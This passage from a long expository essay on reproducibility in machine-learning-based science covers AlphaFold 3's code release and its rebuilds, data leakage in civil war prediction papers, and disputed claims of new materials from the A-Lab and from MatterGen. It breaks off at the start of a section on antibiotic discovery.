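Within days, ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, wrote an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They complained that the website did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predicting how these bind was one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims. The daily limit also made large tests impractical. PoseBusters, a standard test of whether a program can place a small molecule correctly in a protein, has 308 complexes in its current version, so one pass would have taken a month even if the site had accepted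 every molecule. They expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, defended the decision in a statement published in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal's policy is to make data and code available on reasonable request, but its editors accept exceptions after weighing factors including biosecurity and ethics. In such cases they ask for alternatives, such as pseudocode for the reviewers.

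Biosecurity does not explain why a reviewer, who was bound to keep the paper confidential, could not see the code, though it is a serious concern for software that models biological molecules. DeepMind first said that the website balanced researchers' access against the company's business interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reposts a news report from *Nature*. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

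*Nature* also published an editorial acknowledging the missing code and the limits on use. The Fraser Lab in San Francisco, whose head had co-written the letter, replied that outsiders still could not reproduce the paper's figures, and rejected the idea that companies would stop publishing if held to the same rules as everyone else. An opinion article in Undark argued that DeepMind should have posted the work as a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, until it was ready to share the materials. That would have spread the ideas just as quickly without a journal vouching for claims its reviewers could not test.

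Journals can enforce stricter rules. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had pointed to genomics, where researchers also handle sensitive patient data and run complicated software, but generally release their code and data with each paper because the guidelines are clear and journals enforce them.

DeepMind soon changed course and promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, as Goddard (2024) told a mailing list at the University of California, San Francisco, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academic researchers could get the weights, and they had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. The release let people run the model but did not include the training code.

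### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

By then other groups had built similar models from the published description. The Chinese company Baidu described HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 that September. In November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Protenix. They could do this because AlphaFold 3 was trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment.

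A prediction on PoseBusters usually counts as a success if it places the small molecule within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of its true position. Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77% for Chai-1, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The MIT group reported that Boltz-1 was about as accurate as the leading models, and released its weights, training code and training data for any use, including commercial. In June 2025 the group released Boltz-2, which also estimates how strongly a molecule binds.

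These projects support AlphaFold 3's main claim better than a rerun of DeepMind's code would have. Several teams wrote their own software, trained their own weights and still reached similar accuracy, so the result does not depend on an undisclosed trick or a lucky training run. Their models were not exact copies. Chai-1, for example, added input from a separate model of protein sequences. Because the models all learned from the same archive, they may share its gaps. Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix on a collection of newer complexes called Runs N' Poses. All four did much worse on complexes unlike anything in the training data.

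By 2026 outsiders could study AlphaFold 3 itself in detail. Pazienza (2026) ran DeepMind's code with the official weights 20,983 times on six types of chip in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*. For each seed, AlphaFold 3 generates five candidate structures, scores its own confidence in each, and ranks them. Pazienza kept the input, weights, settings and seed the same and changed only the chip. Between two generations of Google's processors, a different candidate ranked first in 18% of 300 predictions.

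The likely cause is rounding, which can swap two candidates with nearly equal scores, just as it swaps near-tied tokens in a language model. The swap usually mattered little because the structures barely changed. Switching chips changed the top candidate from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, in fewer than 4% of predictions, compared with about 10% for a new seed. Users get no warning in AlphaFold 3's documentation or output that the chip can affect the result. Pazienza made five of the six chips agree on nearly every prediction by using more precise arithmetic in the main part of the network and in its matrix multiplications.

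In Pazienza's measurements, which used five seeds for each of 60 complexes, the success rate of AlphaFold 3's final answer differed by up to 6.7 percentage points, or four complexes, between chips. The difference should be smaller on a larger test, but Chai-1's one-point lead on the benchmark is still too small to show that either model is better.

### What each kind of access allows

A company can release some of a model's materials and withhold others, and different materials help answer different questions. Calling a model "open" or "closed" leaves out these distinctions, which matter here.

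| What outsiders have | What they can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether particular predictions are right | Comparing a structure from the AlphaFold 3 website with a laboratory measurement |
| Weights and the code to run them | How the model performs on cases that outsiders choose, and how stable its answers are | Pazienza's comparison of chips |
| Training code | What the developers actually did, and which design choices matter | Changing one part of Boltz-1 and training it again |
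| Training data | What the model had little chance to learn, and which test cases it may have seen before | The shortage of Siemens images that Warren and colleagues disclosed |

Outputs alone are enough when a result is easy to check. The language model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is unreleased, but a computer can still check the proof. But nobody can tell from a cancer score alone whether it is right, and it may take three years to find out. To check the model, outsiders need its scores for a large group of women whose later diagnoses they know. They can get these from a table of predictions, if they trust the developers to have produced it honestly, or by running the model themselves, if they have the weights.

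An outsider who has only a model's weights can measure its accuracy but can't tell whether the published training method would produce a similar model again, or whether the team trained fifty models and reported the best. Finding out requires retraining the model, which takes the data, a lot of money, and either the training code or a very thorough description of the method. Wankowicz and colleagues warned that the cost was becoming prohibitive for universities, and three of the four early rebuilds of AlphaFold 3 did come from companies.

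Even partial information about the training data is useful. DeepMind stated that AlphaFold 3 was trained on structures released up to 30 September 2021. Pazienza could work out from this date that 21 of the 60 test complexes may have been in the training data. This overlap could make the model look more accurate than it would be on a new drug, but it does not affect a comparison between chips, which all ran the same complexes.

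Access to data also helps explain why the two cases turned out so differently. Outsiders could apply for most of the mammograms in McKinney's study, but they had no model to run on them, and applying for data is a slow way to assemble a training set. AlphaFold 3's rivals could download the Protein Data Bank and start work without asking DeepMind for anything. By the time DeepMind released its weights, researchers who could not accept the terms already had alternatives.

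## Civil war prediction, where rerunning the code repeats the error

Releasing a model's code, as AlphaFold 3's critics demanded, lets outsiders look for mistakes but doesn't remove them. Between 2016 and 2019, four teams reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars better than older statistical methods, and all four shared their code and data. Rerunning the code gives nearly the same scores for these models, but *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) showed that the scores were wrong because information about the answers had reached the models.

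Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if its code and data are available and the analysis is correct. This is stricter than Gundersen's definition, under which an independent team can reproduce a mistaken conclusion by following the same documentation. Kapoor and Narayanan chose the stricter standard because otherwise a result caused by a bug would count as reproducible.

### How the answers leak into a test

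To find out whether a model can predict, researchers train it on part of their data and score its predictions on the rest, called the test set. The score is a fair guide to how the model will do on new cases only if the test answers had no influence on the model. Data leakage breaks this condition, so a model can score well even when the data are pure noise.

Suppose 20 cases have outcomes decided by coin flips, and each of 1,000 "predictors" is another 20 coin flips. A typical predictor matches 10 of the 20 outcomes. The chance that a given one matches at least 17 is about 0.13%, so about one in the 1,000 will. A researcher picks that predictor and then splits the cases into 10 for training and 10 for testing. Its 17 matches fall randomly across the two halves, so on average it gets 85% of the test cases right. The test looks independent but isn't, because the researcher used the test cases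 to choose the predictor.

If the researcher splits the cases first, the best of the 1,000 predictors will almost certainly match 9 or 10 of the training cases. It will match only 5 of the test cases on average, because they had no part in choosing it. Rerunning the first analysis can't reveal the problem, because the same code and data give the same inflated score. *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, part of the manual for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns against the same mistake with an example of 200 cases and 10,000 random predictors.

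The effect can be just as large with real data. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, tried to predict young people's attention problems from brain scans. Without leakage, the predictions had a correlation of 0.01 with the actual scores, no better than chance. When the team split the data only after choosing which brain connections to use, the correlation rose to 0.48.

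Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, in three groups:

- **Training and test data mix.** A team may have no separate test set, process all the data together before splitting it, choose predictors using all the data, or have copies of the same record on both sides of the split.
- **A predictor gives away the answer.** One study predicted high blood pressure from records that showed whether patients were taking drugs for it.
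- **The test cases differ from the cases that the claim is about.** They may come from earlier years than the training data, come from the same patients, or leave out the hard cases, such as borderline diagnoses of autism.

Organizers of prediction contests prevent much of this by withholding the test answers. In ordinary research, the person or AI agent building the model usually has all the data from the start.

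### Four papers and a filled-in dataset

Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers on civil war prediction published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and used a test set, and 12 of those shared complete code and data. They read the code of all 12 and found errors in four. These were the only four that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of factors, such as a country's income, into a probability.

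The first of the four, by David Muchlinski and colleagues, appeared in *Political Analysis* in 2016. It used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a civil war would begin in a given country and year. The team measured success by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen war a higher score than a randomly chosen case of peace. The random forest scored 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

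The error was in how Muchlinski's team handled missing data, according to the appendix of Kapoor and Narayanan's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which the team's paper did not mention, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. The team used software that estimates missing values from patterns in the rest of the data. They ran it on the training and test sets together and included the column that recorded whether a war had begun. If the figure for a country's agricultural exports was missing and the outcome was peace, the software filled in a figure typical of peace. The random forest could then predict the outcome from values derived from it.

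This helped the random forest more than logistic regression. The filled-in export figures for peaceful cases clustered in a narrow range, which a random forest can isolate. In logistic regression, the predicted probability can only rise or only fall as a factor increases, so the method can't isolate a middle range.

Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrated the effect on 2,000 artificial cases, half of them wars, with one predictor that was somewhat higher for wars on average. They deleted some of its values, filled the gaps with the same software, and tested a random forest. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, even though deleting data should make prediction harder.

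Others had already examined the paper. The journal checked the team's materials in 2015, but its later replication, *Insufficiencies in Data Material*, found that the materials did not support the paper's claims, because the code tested the random forest on data it had trained on. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg's *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* (2019) criticized how the team had tuned and scored the model, and Yu Wang published another critique the same year. Muchlinski's team replied to both with revised code that still filled in missing values in the training and test data together, an error none of the critics had noticed.

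Wang's critique contained the same error, as did a 2017 paper by Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood. Both reused the filled-in training data that Muchlinski's team had released, and split it into training and test cases after the missing values had been filled in. The filled-in version has "peace" in 777 rows where the original dataset does not record whether a war began. Kapoor and Narayanan could not find out why, because Muchlinski's team had not shared the code that filled in the values.

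The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues in 2019, had a different problem. It predicted whether a civil war was under way, but its predictors included other researchers' counts of civil wars in progress and an estimate of the war's duration that was blank unless a war had begun.

The table compares the best complex model in each paper with the best logistic regression. The scores are AUC, except in the last row, which gives the share of correct predictions.

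| Paper | Complex model, published | Complex model, rerun | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, published | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

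After correction, the complex models had almost no advantage. In Wang's study, the advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, and it reversed when Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models only on earlier years and tested them on later ones. In Kaufman's study, predicting that each country would stay as it was the year before was right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than either model.

The corrected scores for Muchlinski's paper are the least reliable. The original software can't fill in a variable that has no values, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to switch to another program, which may account for part of the drop. The test set also contains only 19 outbreaks of war, too few to show that logistic regression is better. For the papers by Wang and by Colaresi and Mahmood, they kept the original software and ran it separately on the training and test data, which makes the comparison cleaner. They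 warn that even these corrected scores may be too high, because they filled in the test cases as a group, while a real forecaster might see them one at a time.

Even without leakage, testing a model on few wars makes estimates of its performance uncertain. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. Another of the 12, a 2020 paper by Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis, was not among the four with leakage, but its test set had only 11 outbreaks of war. The published AUC was 0.85, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

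Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found the leakage by reading the four papers. They found it because the teams had shared their code, and they have released their own code so that others can check the corrections.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews in which researchers had reported leakage in their own fields. In their 2023 paper, they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, down from 329 papers in the preprint. The total fell mainly because they cut the count from one review, of software that detects Covid-19 in chest scans, from 62 to 16. Their latest tally, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, according to their Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

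This total doesn't measure what share of machine-learning research has leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not sample papers at random, and a single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648. They regard the total as a lower bound, since most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code. The 648 also include papers whose conclusions may be true. Narayanan acknowledges having made such errors more than once.

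Leakage can go unnoticed even in prominent work. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reports that a 2020 *Nature* paper on cancer had more than 600 citations by the time anyone found leakage in it.

### Leakage that changes little

Some leakage hardly affects the result, so the number of affected papers is a poor measure of the harm done. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared results on 2,047 datasets with and without various kinds of leakage. Rescaling all the data to a standard range before splitting it, a common textbook example, changed the average AUC by less than 0.001. Trying ten model setups and keeping the one with the best test score raised it by 0.04. Part of that gain was probably real, because the baseline was a setup picked at random and the gain was still 0.039 with 10,000 rows of data, where luck should matter much less.

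In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 paired comparisons and likewise found that leakage matters most when it involves the test outcomes. Using the test outcomes to choose predictors raised the AUC by 0.019 on average, and copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised it by 0.015. Using all the data, including the test data, to fill in missing values had almost no effect.

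That last result doesn't excuse Muchlinski's team, because Sharma deleted 20% of the values at random and replaced them with each column's median, without using the outcomes. Muchlinski's test set was missing more than 95% of its values, and the software used the outcomes to fill them in. Both papers would describe the step as filling in missing values, so a reader would need the code or a precise description to tell the harmless version from the harmful one.

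Leakage can also make a model look worse. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that adjusting for background variables using all the data, instead of only the training data, lowered the correlation for a reasoning test from 0.30 to 0.21. In small samples, the effect of some kinds of leakage varied widely and could go in either direction.

The most direct way to measure the effect of a suspected leak is to run the analysis on the same split with and without the leak, changing nothing else. This requires the code and the original, unprocessed data. It also works only for leaks that someone has thought of, and the split may be at fault. If researchers shuffle the years before splitting, both runs can train on data from later years than those they are tested on. In datasets where conditions changed over time, Roth found that shuffling raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. Testing the finished model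 on data collected later avoids that problem, though for civil wars it may mean waiting years for enough cases.

### Model info sheets and REFORMS

Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy is the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions that authors submit with a paper. Authors must explain how they kept the training and test data apart when they filled in missing values and chose predictors. They must also say whether the data contain duplicates, why each predictor is legitimate, and how the test cases match the cases the claim is about. If the claim is about the future, they must show that the test data come from a later period than the training data.

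Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war papers. This is weak evidence, because they already knew what the errors were. Muchlinski's team might have written that it filled in missing values with standard software, and a reviewer with little machine learning experience might have accepted that. Researchers can also fill in a sheet incorrectly, and nobody can verify their answers without the code and data.

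*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), the later checklist, covers more than leakage. Nineteen researchers, including Gundersen, wrote its 32 items, which are grouped into eight modules. Researchers who complete it state which population their claim is about, identify the exact version of the data and code, and provide a script that produces every reported result. They also describe every change between the raw data and the data the model used. The checklist has modules on leakage and on measuring uncertainty. One item is the percentage of missing data, reported separately for each outcome. If Muchlinski's team had reported this for the test set, reviewers would have learned that nearly all of its data were missing.

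Kapoor and colleagues support the REFORMS checklist with evidence that checklists have improved reporting in other fields. Better reporting makes errors easier to find, but the evidence does not show that REFORMS reduces wrong results. They expect the checklist to be most useful for research on prediction, and less useful when a model searches for something that a laboratory can easily test, such as a new drug.

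## The A-Lab's new materials and the correction of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan could trace the civil war errors because the original teams had shared their code and data. A claim to have made a new material is harder to check because it depends on what was in the crucible and on what other chemists have already made.

In November 2023, Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder's team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *Nature*. Outside chemists disputed both what the robots had made and whether any of it was new. In January 2026 the team corrected the paper and changed "novel materials" in its title to "inorganic materials".

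### From a computed target to a heated powder

The A-Lab makes inorganic compounds, such as metal oxides and phosphates, by mixing simpler powders and heating them. Its targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. By the database's measure, a compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. The team looked for compounds that were stable or very nearly so, and absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of measured structures. It also removed compositions found in a handbook or in a dataset drawn from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, and the team took its targets from the 146 that were expected to survive in air.

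A machine-learning model trained on 33,343 published procedures then proposed up to five recipes per target. The paper's supplement gives the example of MgNi(PO₃)₄, a phosphate of magnesium and nickel. The first recipe combined the most common sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. For the second, the model found a similar known compound that contains barium instead of nickel, and swapped the barium ingredient for nickel oxide. A separate model suggested a temperature for each recipe, and the lab used the average, 900°C.

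Robot arms weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the software recorded a success and stopped. Otherwise it planned further experiments using active learning, a method in which earlier results determine what to try next.

For the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first recipes produced two intermediate compounds that left only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom to drive the final reaction. The software tried untested ingredient pairs and found a route through a different intermediate, which left 77 millielectronvolts per atom. This route produced a sample that was 75% target compound.

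### How software read the X-ray patterns

The robots' only evidence of success was powder X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at angles θ where the reflected waves arrive in step. For layers a distance d apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, this happens when 2d sin θ is a whole multiple of λ. A detector sweeps through the angles and records a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are where.

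A neural network made the first identification. For each target, the team trained a new version on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. The team simulated 200 patterns per structure, with distortions such as strain and impurities. To estimate confidence, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with different connections switched off, and counted how many gave the same answer.

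A second program checked the identification by Rietveld refinement. This method starts with a proposed structure, calculates the pattern that it should give, and adjusts details such as the size of the unit cell (the block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal) to match the measurement. A common score for the remaining mismatch is

R_wp = √[ Σ w(y_measured − y_calculated)² / Σ w·y_measured² ]

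where y is the X-ray intensity at each angle and w gives more weight to the more precise readings. A perfect match scores zero.

Chemists normally steer this process by hand. The A-Lab used a program trained by reinforcement learning to lower R_wp in few steps. Its training data were eight patterns, all from samples of Li₂MnO₃, and the team tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. This was little data for judging targets that together contained 33 elements.

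The original paper reported success for 41 of 58 targets, or 71%. It added that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 before.

### Why two structures can give the same pattern

Most of the later dispute concerned order, meaning how different atoms are arranged in a crystal. In a crystal with equal amounts of two metals, the metals may alternate in a fixed pattern or occupy the same set of positions at random. Chemists call the random version disordered, although its atoms still sit on a regular grid.

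A single row of two kinds of atoms, A and B, shows how hard it can be to tell an ordered arrangement from a random one. X-rays scatter off electrons, so an atom's scattering strength is roughly its number of electrons. At some angles, the waves from neighboring atoms arrive exactly in step and their strengths add. Each pair then contributes the strength of A plus the strength of B on average, whether the row is ordered or random, so both arrangements give the same main peaks.

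The ordered row, A-B-A-B, repeats only every second atom, and this longer repeat allows extra peaks between the main ones. At those angles, neighboring atoms are exactly out of step, so each pair contributes A − B. In the random row these contributions cancel on average and the extra peaks disappear. A peak's intensity is the square of the combined strength, so relative to a main peak, an extra peak has an intensity of about

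[(A − B) / (A + B)]²

Magnesium has 12 electrons and nickel has 28, which gives (16/40)², or 16%, a peak that is easy to see. Tin has 50 and antimony 51, which gives (1/101)², or about 0.01%, far too little to find in an ordinary measurement. Real crystals are more complicated, but the size of the peak still depends on the pair of metals, so powder diffraction can show whether the predicted order is there for some pairs but not others.

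Standard stability calculations can't put half an atom of tin and half an atom of antimony in one position. The Materials Project therefore represents every compound as ordered, including many that are actually disordered. If chemists already know the disordered version, the database may list an ordered copy of it as a new compound.

### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticized the paper soon after it appeared, Chemistry World reported. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes his letter to *Nature*, in which he argued that some of the calculated patterns were so far from the measured ones that the central claim could not stand.

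Palgrave and chemists at Princeton then checked the results compound by compound. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products: the 41 from the A-Lab paper and two more that the A-Lab team had made by reheating failed samples by hand. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the sample. The table covers the other 36, many of which had more than one problem.

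| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very poorly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's fit left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all of them with two of the starting powders, which had not fully reacted, and two known compounds. One of the known compounds, the disordered version of the target, made up only 21% of the sample in their analysis.

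Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two compounds the team finished by hand. The prediction gave magnesium and nickel separate positions, which should produce a diffraction peak near 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak, and the team's published structure file has the two metals mixed at random. Chemists have studied random mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide for many years. The side of the unit cell is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and it changes steadily in between. The sample's was 4.203, about a quarter of the way to nickel oxide, so about a quarter of its metal was nickel, as in the recipe. The team had made the right composition, but as a well-known random mixture rather than the predicted crystal.

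Any order in Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ would be between tin and antimony, so the diffraction pattern can't confirm it. A disordered compound with the same composition, plus some leftover tin oxide, fits the data well. The A-Lab reported five such lead-antimony oxides, but chemists had already described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They accepted that it had made three of its targets as predicted, which would be a success rate of 5%, but other groups had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023. The most convincing of the three was CaFe₂P₂O₉, which the A-Lab made after its software changed the synthesis route.

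They traced the errors to a habit of looking only for confirmation. The A-Lab's analysis tested whether the target could explain the pattern, but it also needed to test whether known compounds could explain it equally well. R_wp alone is not enough to decide this, because a missing peak may invalidate a claim about order and still raise the score no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does.

Their own conclusion is somewhat too strong for part of the list. They refitted only some of the 43 patterns, and for several compounds they showed that the evidence for a new material was missing, not that the material was already known. For example, they found no earlier report of Mn₂VPO₇, which mixes phosphate and vanadate. The A-Lab may have made it, but the fit is too poor to confirm that.

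### The reply and the correction

Ceder's group conceded early on that the A-Lab's analysis fell short of what human experts do, according to Leeman and colleagues. But the group argued that the system quickly proves a substance can be made, and that chemists can then improve the recipe and study the product. It also said the materials were new to the A-Lab because they were not in its training data. Leeman and colleagues objected that the diffraction patterns often did not prove the robots had made the target, and that readers of a paper with "novel materials" in its title would not take "novel" to mean new to one machine.

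The correction came more than two years after publication. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues adopted the narrower meaning of "novel" and removed the word from the title. They also went through the diffraction patterns again by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The count changed as follows:

| Step | Successes | Targets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 41 | 58 | 71% |
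| Remove Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which was in the training data by mistake | 40 | 57 | 70% |
| Stop counting four inconclusive compounds as successes | 36 | 57 | 63% |

The 17 outright failures are the same in both versions. The correction removes Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ from both the successes and the targets because it was in the training data, a form of leakage. The four inconclusive compounds remain among the targets, but their X-ray diffraction patterns are too similar to those of other known compounds to show what the samples contain. The success rate for individual recipes fell further, from 37% to 30%.

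For each of the 36 remaining successes, the team checked whether any other known compound could explain the peaks, and reports that only a fit including the target was satisfactory. The critics had asked for this comparison. The same team reanalyzed the same measurements, so the check is not an independent reproduction. The check also does not show that the samples were pure, and many contain prominent by-products.

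The corrected paper still counts 36 successes, whereas the critique accepted only three. (The 36 in the critique's table are a different set, which includes the two compounds finished by hand.) Much of the gap comes from the definition of success. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the sample contains either the ordered structure or a partly disordered version of it, so a disordered lead-antimony oxide from the 1980s counts as a success. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this standard because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic behavior. They also objected to predicting an ordered compound, making the known disordered one, and calling it new.

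Both sides can therefore be right about many of the same samples. The corrected definition is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a compound with a chosen composition and basic structure, and making 36 compounds in 17 days is still impressive. But the definition gives little support to a claim of discovery. The paper no longer says that 52 targets had never been made. It now says that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of them.

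In PubMed Central's copy of the A-Lab paper, the corrected abstract gives 36 compounds from 57 targets, but a summary line just below it still gives 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

### What the released data could settle

The correction was possible because the team had published its evidence for every claimed success. The supplement contained a plot of each measured pattern with the A-Lab's fit, and a file describing the fitted structure. The plots showed the missing peaks, and the structure files showed that in eight cases the team had fitted a structure other than the predicted one. Readers could not have identified those eight cases from the article alone.

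Leeman and colleagues had only plots of the measurements, so they had to recover the numbers with software that traces graphs. The software could not follow the dots that marked the data, so they reconstructed the data by adding the fitted curve to the plotted difference between fit and data. They also lacked the settings of the X-ray instrument, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. The A-Lab team did release the code for choosing targets, proposing recipes, identifying compounds and planning new experiments.

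Some questions would have stayed open even with perfect files, because the robots never made the necessary measurement:

- **Order.** In MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the clearest sign of the predicted order is a peak at 9.3 degrees, and the A-Lab's scans began at 10. For metals with similar numbers of electrons, a wider scan would not help. Neutron diffraction often would, because neutrons scatter off atomic nuclei.
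- **Composition.** The predicted pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known phosphate with nickel and no calcium. Showing that calcium had entered the crystal would take a chemical analysis of the product, preferably from a pure sample.
- **Novelty.** No measurement of a sample can show that nobody has made it before. The ICSD is incomplete, especially for disordered compounds. A disordered form of another target, MgCuP₂O₇, has been in the literature since 1990 but is not in the database.

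Adam's far more detailed record had a similar limit, since it could not reveal the biology that Adam's model left out.

Later projects have had the same problem. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), which describes attempts to make 34 predicted materials, discusses an earlier study in which Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16 targets from a database. Six of those seven had apparently been reported before. According to the 2026 paper, the only way to judge disorder from powder diffraction is to fit both an ordered and a disordered model.

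Software can do more of this comparison. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that considers several explanations for each powder pattern instead of settling on one. That addresses the habit of looking only for confirmation, but when two explanations predict the same peaks, a program can at best report the tie. The problem is becoming more pressing as laboratories automate further. The A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

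### MatterGen's showcase compound

In January 2025, Claudio Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft published MatterGen in *Nature*. MatterGen is a generative model that proposes crystal structures with requested properties, whereas the A-Lab took its targets from a database. To demonstrate the model, the team used it to design a hard material, TaCr₂O₆, and made a sample in the laboratory. The sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing the same positions, and the team reported this openly.

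Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the material was not new. Chemists first described a disordered oxide with equal parts tantalum and chromium in 1971, and others published its structure the next year. The two published structures look different until one is rotated a quarter turn, after which they match within the measurement error. The 1972 structure was in the reference collection that Microsoft used to check whether MatterGen's proposals were new. The model's training data included three ordered versions of that structure.

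Microsoft had released the measured pattern and the refinement file, so Juelsholt could work from the original numbers instead of tracing a graph. The refinement had mistakenly set the vibration of the crystal's atoms to zero. Vibration weakens the peaks in the pattern, and a fit that leaves it out can compensate by changing the proportions of the metals. With realistic vibration, Juelsholt found that tantalum made up 43% of the metal, compared with 33% in Microsoft's analysis and 50% in the known compound. The mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns fell from 3.6 to 1.5, on a measure where 1 is ideal.

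Juelsholt concludes that the sample is closer to the old compound than to the predicted one, though 43% is nearly midway between the two. Microsoft did not fully describe its instrument, so Juelsholt had to guess at one correction and acknowledges that the new figure may also be wrong. A fit with much less vibration gave 41%, which is marginally closer to the prediction, but it matched the data less well.

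The case against novelty does not depend on that figure, because chemists have known for decades that tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of disordered oxides with this structure. Juelsholt concedes that nobody had reported the exact proportions MatterGen proposed, and chemists disagree about whether a new point in a known series is a new material. It might count as one if it were unusually useful, but Microsoft measured a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 169 gigapascals for its sample, below the published value of 181 for the 1971 compound.

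The subtitle of Juelsholt's paper says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", which is more than this evidence supports. The training data contained close relatives of TaCr₂O₆, but not that composition. Juelsholt also checked MatterGen's other public predictions and found no more known compounds, apart from some iron-based oxides that Zeni and colleagues had themselves flagged as probably ordered versions of disordered materials. For one of these, Mn₅Fe₃O₈, stretching the predicted unit cell by less than 2% in one direction makes its calculated pattern identical to that of the disordered version.

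Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, so the paper includes no reply from Microsoft. Juelsholt praises them for releasing all their materials and asks why *Nature*'s reviewers did not notice a crystal whose atoms never move.

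## Antibiotic candidates from a neural network and the substructures behind its scores

A claim that a molecule kills bacteria is easier to check than a claim to have made a new crystal. Anyone who can get the molecule can add it to a culture and see whether the bacteria grow. Neural networks have found several such molecules since 2020, and other laboratories can test them without knowing how the networks work. Chemists also want to know why a network scored a molecule highly, because the reason might lead them to related drugs. In 2023 a group at MIT and the Broad Institute identified chemical substructures that appeared to account for its networks' scores, and tested these explanations in the laboratory.

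### Halicin

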